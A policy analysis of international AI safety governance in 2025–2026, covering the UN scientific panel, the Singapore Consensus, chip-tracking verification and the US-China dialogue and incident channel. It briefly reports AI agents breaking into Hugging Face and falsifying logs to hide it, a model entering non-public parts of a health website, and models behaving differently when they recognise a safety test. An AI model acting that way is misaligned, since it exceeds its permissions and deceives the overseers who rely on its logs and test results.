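The panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they are to summarize existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, without telling governments what to do. Military uses are outside their mandate. The Dialogue is an annual meeting where governments, companies and researchers compare their experience of governing AI. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can inspect data centres or make binding rules.

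The United States still voted against appointing the panel's members when the General Assembly considered them in February 2026, and its delegate said that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. Only Paraguay joined it in opposition, while 117 countries voted in favour. These included China and Russia, as well as many American allies in Europe and Asia, some of which had joined Pax Silica two months earlier. Those Pax Silica members evidently saw no contradiction between joining an American supply chain and supporting a UN panel.

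The vote is hard to explain as a rejection of safety rules, because the panel's experts can only report what research has found. The American government had already stated a broader objection in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI.

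Yet Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system for verification, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. The proposal did not subject AI itself to international checks, but even this administration did not regard every task at the UN as an attack on American sovereignty.

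### A disputed venue or a disputed rule

Part of the American objection appears to be to the UN as a venue, because the United States has considered similar measures elsewhere. In June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva security centre GCSP, cites the order as a sign that governments increasingly favour testing models before release. The United States has also discussed an incident channel with China. It seems willing to test models and exchange warnings when it can negotiate the terms itself.

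But the same order rejected mandatory licensing, and in his Shenzhen speech Trump objected to more than where rules are negotiated. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". The phrase "anything to control or stifle SI" would cover a limit on development negotiated in any forum. Moving negotiations out of the UN could therefore help countries agree on testing or incident reports, but probably not on capping frontier models.

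China prefers the UN as the forum for AI governance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which a mostly Chinese group wrote for the World Internet Conference, recommends putting the UN at the centre. It blames export controls and a "zero-sum game mindset" for leaving less room to cooperate. This argument suits the Chinese government but isn't only the government's, since a researcher at Cambridge co-led the project.

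Each government's voting strength is an obvious explanation for the venue it prefers. The United States lost by 117 to 2 in the General Assembly, where every state has one vote, but it largely chooses its partners in Pax Silica. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to distrust the UN majority in 1946. A dispute over the venue can thus block a safety agreement between governments that fear the same danger, even if they agree completely about what AI is for.

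### Sovereignty as an obstacle

The case against sovereign AI is that it is meant to prevent things that safety agreements may require, such as foreign inspections of national data centres and foreign judgements about which models are safe enough to use.

Even partner countries resist outside authority. In May 2026 a Philippine official, Joshua Bingcang, said the United States had asked for a planned Pax Silica industrial zone in his country to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff. He said the Philippines had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said he had wanted legal certainty for investors. The dispute was about investment, but a safety inspectorate would also have to settle whose law applies.

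But governments resisted inspections long before anyone spoke of sovereign AI. The partial test ban of 1963 suited Khrushchev, who suspected inspectors of spying, because it required none. Much of the resistance to inspecting data centres would probably exist under any vision of AI. But sovereign AI increases the number of governments building large models. If twenty governments train them instead of two, a limit on development needs more signatures and more inspectors.

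The builders' dependence partly offsets this. Many sovereign AI projects run on American chips, so a supplier can attach safety conditions to a sale.

### Sovereignty as a reason to agree

The opposing argument is that governments that want control over AI have a strong reason to fear losing it. Israel's government has used a version of this argument to support alliances. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* quotes Erez Askal, who heads the country's National AI Directorate, as saying that true technological sovereignty "is not built in isolation". He calls the alternative "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which countries jointly protect their technology and reduce their dependence on outside suppliers.

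But a government can lose control of AI if a supplier cuts off access, someone steals the system, or the system stops obeying its operators. Askal was talking about suppliers and theft. Officials who worry about those may never consider that the system could stop obeying, so a government that wants sovereignty will not necessarily support research or limits that would keep AI under human control.

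G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to the Emirati government, was one of the sixteen companies that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit. Its framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, and according to GCSP, models that cross them face more scrutiny. The opinion piece treats the framework as a sign that the Emirates share other countries' fears. The framework is some evidence that ambitions for sovereign AI are compatible with safety work, but it is weaker evidence about the state, because a company wrote it and can rewrite it.

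A second G42 proposal, made in February 2026, bears more directly on inspection. The company offered to use cryptographic tracking, instead of occasional audits, to provide continuous, verifiable information about where its advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the Emirates later proposed a similar platform for all of Pax Silica. The newsletter uses AI to help write its articles, and it describes an offer rather than a tested system.

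Still, a country that wants sovereign AI was offering to let a foreign power monitor its data centres. It probably did so to get the chips, much as India accepted the ozone treaty once it came with money and technology. The United States did not offer to let the Emirates monitor American data centres in return. The checks may not have mattered much, since a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East links a later relaxation of American chip controls to Emirati support in the conflict with Iran.

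The same kind of tracking could help verify a limit on large training runs, because inspectors would need to know where the chips are and how they are being used. Pax Silica's members make or control much of the equipment for producing advanced chips, so they could demand such tracking from every buyer. The ozone treaty's parties applied similar pressure when they threatened to close their markets to countries outside the treaty. China would be the hardest case because it makes its own chips and, after years of export controls, would have reason to see the demand as another attempt to hold it back.

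## Scientists and safety frameworks: where the lists of dangers coincide

American and Chinese researchers have agreed that tools for tracking chips deserve more study. They were among more than 100 people from 11 countries who met in Singapore in April 2025 to decide which research would do most to make AI safe. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which came out of that meeting, has a list of research priorities that includes hardware that shows who is running what, and where. It is some of the best evidence that people can share a view of AI's dangers even if their governments want different things from AI.

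### The Singapore Consensus

The eight-member committee that wrote the first draft included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contributed, as did researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The US government has put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell it, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke note in The Wire China.

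The committee based its draft on the International AI Safety Report, a research review backed by 33 governments, and on the research plans of several laboratories. It sent the draft to everyone at the meeting and revised it over several rounds of comments. The contributors took part as individuals, so the text does not bind OpenAI or Tsinghua. They also covered only technical research, not policy, where they would probably have disagreed more.

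The contributors labelled some research an "area of mutual interest", meaning that competitors would gain by sharing it widely. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share safety information. Their examples were risk thresholds, risk-management standards, some methods of verification and some tests of dangerous abilities. A company that found that a new system could help criminals anywhere in the world, for example, might want to warn its rivals. But the contributors thought that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be too sensitive to share.

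They disagreed about how likely the worst outcomes are. According to the text, some experts find a loss of control over AI implausible and others find it likely. As with the Cold War hotline, people could agree on a precaution while disagreeing about the danger.

The scientists met again on 18 and 19 May 2026, this time with participants from 13 countries, and published a new edition in July. The contributors now included staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and a research institute under China's industry ministry. Britain, Japan and South Korea sent people from their AI safety institutes to both meetings, but neither list of contributors includes a US federal agency.

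The new edition is more urgent. In 2025 the contributors wrote that AI could not yet escape human control. In 2026 they warned that some models can recognize a safety test and behave differently during it, which makes the results less reliable. The original three fields of research were assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them in use. The contributors added a fourth, preparing society for accidents and misuse. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs. The contributors also called for hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a promise without revealing secrets.

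The contributors also call managing the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download, a shared international interest. This is the most surprising addition, because China promotes open-source AI and Alibaba publishes some of the most popular models. But the contributors ask only for research, for example on removing dangerous knowledge from a model before its release. Chinese officials could support that research without restricting any Chinese company.

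### What rivals can safely share

A government also needs to know which research it can share without helping its rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four ways in which cooperation could backfire:

- It could make AI more powerful everywhere.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could reveal secrets.
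- It could give a hostile partner the chance to plant a hidden flaw.

They conclude that rivals could work together more easily on verification and written protocols than on testing models or building shared infrastructure.

Verification does well because inspectors only check a claim that somebody has made, such as how much computing power a training run used, and do not have to learn how the model works. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still learn about its security systems, and a partner that helps to design a verification tool might build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

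Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. A common definition of an AI incident, for example, would help governments compare their reports without revealing anything about their models.

Testing is harder to share because testers try to get the best possible performance from a model, and developers can use what they learn to improve products. For example, testers found that models solve many problems better when told to "think step by step", and developers built this instruction into some of their products. As RAND also warned, a test for a dangerous ability can help someone develop that ability. Tests for bias or false statements carry less risk. Shared infrastructure has a similar problem, since researchers can use a computing cluster for dangerous work as well as for safety.

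*The Singapore Consensus* cites Bucknall and colleagues in support of cooperation on "risk evaluations", although they put evaluations among the areas where cooperation is harder. They do not rule out such cooperation, and *The Singapore Consensus* recommends only some kinds of testing, so the two papers differ mostly in emphasis.

A bigger difficulty is that all of these researchers work at Western institutions and ranked the areas by technical risk. Chinese officials might rank them differently. Cooperating on verification looks fairly safe technically, but Khrushchev saw inspectors as spies. Protocols may therefore be the better place to start. That would also fit Ding's finding that rivals share simple nuclear safety devices more easily than complex ones.

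### Comparing official documents

Scientists can agree on dangers that their governments ignore, so official documents are a better test of what governments fear. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, collected in April 2024 and read in the original languages. Most came from governments and companies, and a few came from legal scholars. The researchers marked 430 passages by the risk or type of rule discussed. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Their findings are therefore better evidence of what governments fear than the Bletchley Declaration, which governments may have signed partly out of politeness.

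Two of the researchers graded each overlap independently and settled their differences by discussion. They did not publish how often their initial grades matched.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; simulated attacks |
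| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

The documents thus agree most on ordinary product quality. Agreement on dangerous capabilities, the category closest to catastrophe, is rated only moderate. Within that category, the documents overlap most on chemical and biological weapons, although American ones mention these more often. The two countries also tend to ask different questions about these weapons. The White House under Biden asked how much a model would help somebody build one, compared with searching the internet. A Chinese state institute tested models for advice on hazardous chemicals as part of "content security", a category that also covered gambling and pornography. Both countries worry about the theft of model weights, but American documents show much more concern about AI that persuades people or escapes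 human control.

The American half of the study is badly out of date because it relies heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues expect American policy to stay fairly constant in areas such as technical standards, but they finished their analysis before the change of president.

### Four dangers in two texts

A more optimistic comparison appeared in Geneva in July 2026. A Forbes article republished by GCSP names four "risks nobody disputes": cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. It draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank that studied countries including the United States, China, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. GCSP hosted the launch but did not endorse the findings, according to the disclaimer on its *The essential convergence*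 (2026).

A Chinese standard and an American law give a rough check on the claim. The standard, which China's national committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260) issued in 2024, sets basic requirements for generative AI services. Siddiqui and colleagues describe parts of it, and Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote others in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. The law is SB 53, which California passed in 2025 to regulate frontier AI.

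| Danger | TC260 standard | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI that writes malware | AI that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight |
| Biological and chemical weapons | In one version, but not in a later draft | Expert-level help with making or releasing them |
| Manipulation | Bans content that incites subversion | Not among its catastrophic risks |
| Loss of control | AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself | AI that evades its developer or user |

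Only cyberattacks and loss of control appear clearly in both lists. The omission of weapons may not mean much, because the committee could have moved the subject to another document. In a later white paper on arms control, the Chinese government said risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals were "increasingly prominent", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

The two texts differ more deeply on manipulation, and here governments' ideas of what AI is for seem to matter. The Chinese government wants AI to support social stability, so it fears AI that spreads political dissent. Vance attacked European rules on misinformation in his Paris speech. If governments jointly promised to fight manipulation, they could therefore end up arguing about who decides what counts as manipulation.

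The Strategic Foresight Group's proposed global compact aims to prevent only two dangers, an irreversible loss of control and AI that enables weapons of mass destruction, according to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026).

SB 53 is also only a state law. It is evidence of what Californian legislators fear, but the Trump administration opposes mandatory licensing and might not accept requirements like SB 53's in a deal with China.

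### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so translators into English have to choose between them. In English, safety usually means preventing accidents and security means stopping attackers. Siddiqui and colleagues call the TC260 text "Safety Requirements", while Wasil and Durgin call it "Security Requirements". In 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed an "Artificial Intelligence Security Commitment", which Bucknall and colleagues describe as "safety-focused".

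The word *anquan* can also cover political control. The TC260 standard's list of the main *anquan* risks of AI-generated content includes content that violates "core Socialist values" or harms the nation's image. A Chinese official who promises to improve AI *anquan* might therefore mean better tests for biological weapons, stronger protection against hackers, or stricter censorship. An American official could welcome the tests and the protection against hackers but reject the censorship.

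The ambiguity helps diplomats write declarations, because each side can read the text in its own way. It would do more harm in an incident channel, where an official must decide quickly whether an event is serious enough to report. The two governments could avoid most of the problem by agreeing on a list of events to report, such as the theft of a model or an AI agent breaking into another country's computers. The Chinese think tank CICIR has called for shared risk terms.

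### Missing thresholds

Governments can name the same danger and still disagree about when it becomes unacceptable. GCSP's article reports that South Korea's AI law, a TC260 framework and a draft bill in the US Congress all identify the most powerful models by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold near 10²⁶ calculations. This helps governments decide which models to examine, but not which ones are too dangerous to release.

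SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Under the TC260 standard, companies should "pay close attention" to AI that could deceive people or copy itself, but it sets no threshold of harm. The standard is much more exact about forbidden content, and requires companies to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" requests three times in a row or five times in a day.

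### Scientists and governments

Researchers may also fail to persuade their own governments. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, but that there is a strong Chinese appetite for cooperation on risks. Wasil and Durgin found Chinese computer scientists who warned that rapidly self-improving AI would be catastrophic by default. But they were looking for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection does not show how common this view is. Experts whom the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford brought together in 2024 thought no single institution or process could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks.

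Governments can depart from what scientists agree on, as they did after the 1958 conference on verifying a nuclear test ban. The countries that set up an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024 left Chinese institutions out, so the people who test frontier models for each government have had fewer chances to compare methods. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* is more pessimistic about the summer in which the Strategic Foresight Group announced a convergence. Both assessments can be right, because governments can fear the same dangers and still build separate institutions.

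Supporters of dialogue reply that rivals may need only a shared sense of danger to start negotiating, as GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues. Some precedents support this view. Chemists warned about the ozone layer 13 years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Bucknall and colleagues add that American and Soviet experts jointly tested ways to verify limits on nuclear tests, which helped later arms control.

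The AI cases are less convincing. In October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists meeting at Ditchley Park in England called for coordinated action on AI safety. Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration soon afterwards, but Britain had been preparing its summit for months. In March 2024, a similar group met in Beijing and proposed "red lines", including AI that copies itself without permission, but China stayed out of the ministers' plan for risk thresholds in Seoul two months later. At Lima, the commitment on nuclear weapons came from the US government rather than from scientists.

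The UN's scientific panel is a clearer example, because an expert advisory body had recommended it before the General Assembly created it. However, governments mostly agreed to receive more lists of dangers.

In May 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a protocol that could be a stronger case. He told CNBC that the United States and China would try to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. A year earlier, Siddiqui and colleagues had urged the two governments to discuss almost exactly this. There is no evidence that officials took the idea from them, and neither government needed scientists to point out the danger from terrorists.

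## The US-China dialogue on superintelligence, 2026

Bessent announced the protocol on terrorists the same month Donald Trump visited Beijing. By the end of September 2026, the two governments had also agreed to start a dialogue on AI and set up an incident channel. In November, according to Bessent, their presidents agreed on a principle for military AI. These commitments are shallow, but the two countries made them while each was still trying to beat the other.

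### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. He and Xi Jinping said they wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". According to Fudan University, their meeting gave AI a more practical place in US-China talks. A few days later, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI. Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

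Terrorism was a convenient danger to start with, because an attack by a third party would help neither government in the AI race. But the surest way to keep a model from terrorists is to withhold its weights, and many Chinese companies compete by publishing their models' weights. A strict version of the promise would probably disadvantage China more than the United States.

Some specialists saw little progress at the Beijing summit. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' summaries and found that they used the same words for different things. The US promoted its deals, while China promoted a doctrine. Junmin Wang, a sociologist quoted in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

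Reuters reported on 21 July that officials were planning the AI talks. Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious, according to Asia Times (2026). They said Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing its lead, especially after so many countries had joined China in founding WAICO. They also expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI despite the talks, and it did so in November.

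The Chinese government said very little in advance. When a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning on 7 September whether talks would take place within weeks, she replied only that the two sides were in contact about AI (Phoenix TV's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？外交部回应* (2026)).

The talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, represented the United States. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the trade discussions, followed by one sentence on AI. Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)).

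Four days later He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, held under their trade mechanism (Securities Times' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026)). The two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, so either he meant the first dialogue within that mechanism or he was ignoring the earlier talks.

Putting AI into the trade talks had the advantage that He Lifeng and Bessent are senior enough to speak for their governments and already met regularly. But they also bargain over tariffs and export controls, so a quarrel about chips could easily spread to the talks on AI risk. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings.

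### The incidents of summer 2026

Between the May summit and the New York talks, it became public that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without permission during a safety exercise. The agents then tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA reports.

In June, another OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website during an internal training and testing exercise. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

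Trump and Xi had already agreed to the dialogue in May, before the incidents, but the incidents may have changed what it was about. In May the stated worry was that people would misuse models. By 21 September Bessent was describing an emergency hotline and naming agents that escape control as one of the main risks on which he wanted the two countries to agree (Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026)). A hotline would be useful if an American agent turned up in a Chinese power company's network, but it would do little to stop a terrorist from downloading a model.

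This evidence is circumstantial. Bessent did not say that the break-ins had changed his mind, and Xi had called for measures against loss of control in July for reasons of his own. Trump seemed the least affected. CNA's report on the September summit, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, notes that he had repeatedly dismissed fears of AI threatening humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control.

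### The Washington summit

Xi ended a three-day visit to Washington on Friday 25 September. That night the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet on the results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the two commitments on AI. The countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", which would meet next "by November 2026", and had agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents.

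China's foreign ministry confirmed both commitments the next day, as part of an eight-point consensus that also covered tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to the Indian newspaper Mint.

Neither commitment restricts what a company may build. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline.

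Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", and he did not want to open up American AI to China (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. He could still accept the AI safety channel because it did not require him to give up anything he wanted from AI.

### Two names for one dialogue

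The White House called the new forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the two presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name.

China neither confirmed nor denied this. Its foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to Mint. It added that AI was still developing and that all parties could look for consensus as things changed. Chinese officials continued to use the term "artificial intelligence".

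If the two visions of AI were a serious obstacle, they could easily have caused trouble over the dialogue's name. China's government promotes AI as a tool for factories and clinics, and it could have refused to join a forum named after a machine that surpasses people. It didn't have to, because the American term "superintelligence" is now a name for AI in general. The Pax Silica countries dealt with the same problem in November by using a footnote.

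The names could still cause confusion about which systems the channel covers. According to Yeni Şafak's *US and China reach $30B tariff consensus* (2026), the two sides agreed to use "super intelligence" for "applicable technologies", which suggests that some AI would not count. But Trump's executive order gives the term the same broad meaning that US law gives AI. An American official who read "applicable technologies" narrowly might see no duty to report an accident caused by a simple program, even if a Chinese official expected a warning about accidents involving any AI.

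### Bessent's speech and the two agendas

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, and to be able to alert each other directly to a serious incident.

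He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries and said their interests would not always coincide. He did not suggest that the two countries had to settle those differences first.

At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said the two countries should put cooperation first and manage their disagreements (Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026)). He also called their joint efforts to improve AI governance indispensable (etnet's *【ＡＩ】美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026)). But two days later, China Daily published an editorial accusing the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while limiting high-technology exports to China. The newspaper asked the United States not to politicize technical questions.

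China's official summary did not list topics for November. The nearest thing to a Chinese agenda is Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It cites someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been short in September and that the two sides meant to make progress on specific problems in November. It describes three directions for the talks:

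- Agree on how to classify and grade risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
- Settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report.
- Let China take a full part in discussions of AI, and let more countries be heard.

Both agendas include incident reports, but the Chinese one is more demanding, because Bessent did not mention deadlines or consequences for failing to report. Bessent also wants to compare tests, which the Chinese list does not directly address, while China wants to bring in other countries, which Bessent did not propose. The disagreement over other countries continues the dispute about the UN and has little to do with whether AI is for productivity or primacy.

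### The chip restrictions of 16 November

Three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips with an interim rule. Under earlier rules, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent time on them in other countries' data centres. The interim rule restricts this remote access and increases scrutiny of chip exports to several countries.

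Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was tightening the chip controls while he led the dialogue on AI risk. He told CNBC that the race and the safety talks were "two very different" matters, that the United States had to stay ahead, and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*).

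Domestic politics may help explain the timing. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned after confirming a relationship with a businesswoman. American officials suspected her of working for China and were investigating her over possible chip smuggling. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless. The episode put pressure on the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls, and a tougher rule was an obvious way to respond. Bessent said the subject did not come up in Shenzhen.

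Under the rule, Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chips with a licence, though Bessent said they were ordering few because China was trying to build its own. The rule also did not stop Xi from meeting Trump or talking about AI risk. Strict export controls were already in force when September's commitments were made, so controls alone do not prevent every agreement on AI.

### Trump's two positions in Shenzhen

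On 19 November Xi told the leaders at the APEC summit that countries must unite to keep trade and technology open (Associated Press, *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk*, 2026). In the speech in which he opposed "globalist regulation", Trump also vowed to block rules that could "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", VOA reports. He called the technology "almost completely good", but also said "we have to watch it".

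After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. At a White House press conference on 20 November he said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", and that China was second in the race.

These statements are easier to reconcile if Trump objects mainly to rules written by international bodies, and not to rules he negotiates with Xi himself. However, he gave Fox News a different criterion, saying he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". By that standard, a rule is acceptable if it costs American companies little. An incident channel and a promise about military commanders would qualify, but a cap on training frontier models probably would not, whoever negotiated it.

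Trump has not published any joint rule, so "moderate" could mean almost anything. His language about winning is more informative. In the worked game, a government that expects a very large prize for the winner refuses limits when its rival would hold back anyway, but it can still gain from a channel to that rival. Trump's behaviour in 2026 fits that pattern fairly well, though he may have been telling each audience what it wanted to hear.

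### The understanding on military AI

In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that people must take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". He said they also agreed that the technology should not act autonomously in major military actions (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He called this one of the major achievements of the trip.

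This understanding is not in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). China's foreign ministry used similar language and did not mention limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

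| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, November | People involved in any military decision; no autonomous major actions | AI in general to stay under human control |

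China has not contradicted Bessent, and human control of AI in general would include military AI. But Xi has used such phrases since at least July, and they don't commit the Chinese army to anything specific. The two presidents may have discussed military decisions at length, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific promise.

Bessent's own wording was also loose. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would require a person to take part in each choice of target, while the second would let a general approve an offensive and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the rule would work or how anyone would monitor it.

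Both countries' armed forces would have reasons to prefer the weaker version. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army had tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand American use of AI and drones. Liao thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever an AI system recommends.

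The understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, the subject of the 2024 Lima statement, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing. It is an equally poor test of whether different visions of AI obstruct agreements, because both governments want military speed, and that is a likelier reason to keep the rule vague than their different visions.

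### The round that was due in November

It is uncertain whether the dialogue took place in November. EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date separate from the APEC summit. A few days later the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had formally confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were preparing for it through the trade mechanism (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). It did not say which official had confirmed the date. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin said only that the next round was set for November.

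There seems to be no account of a meeting on the 27th. The status of both the dialogue and the channel was still unclear in early December, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. Bessent and He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen either.

A US-China working group on farm trade, which also came out of the year's summits, held its first session in Beijing that week, on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry published a summary the next day (Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*). A general breakdown in relations is therefore unlikely to explain the silence on AI.

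The new chip rule may have made Chinese officials less willing to meet, but none has said so in public. The governments may instead have met quietly, since an exchange about recent accidents, unlike one about soybeans, would involve secrets. Or they may have counted the presidents' conversation on 19 November as the exchange they had promised. The American phrase "by November 2026" allows that reading, and The Korea Times said in September that it appeared to refer to the Shenzhen summit.

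If the round did take place, it has produced nothing that outsiders can see.

### What the channel lacks

EconoTimes points out that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident, or what a government should do after it receives an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an incident means a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI, or a market crash.

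Experts have suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. The table applies both thresholds to invented cases.

| Event | Unauthorized access by an agent | Serious harm |
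|---|---|---|
| An American agent shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers | Report | Report |
| A Chinese agent enters a US government website but takes nothing | Report | Probably not |
| A thief copies the weights of a frontier model | Not covered | Not yet |

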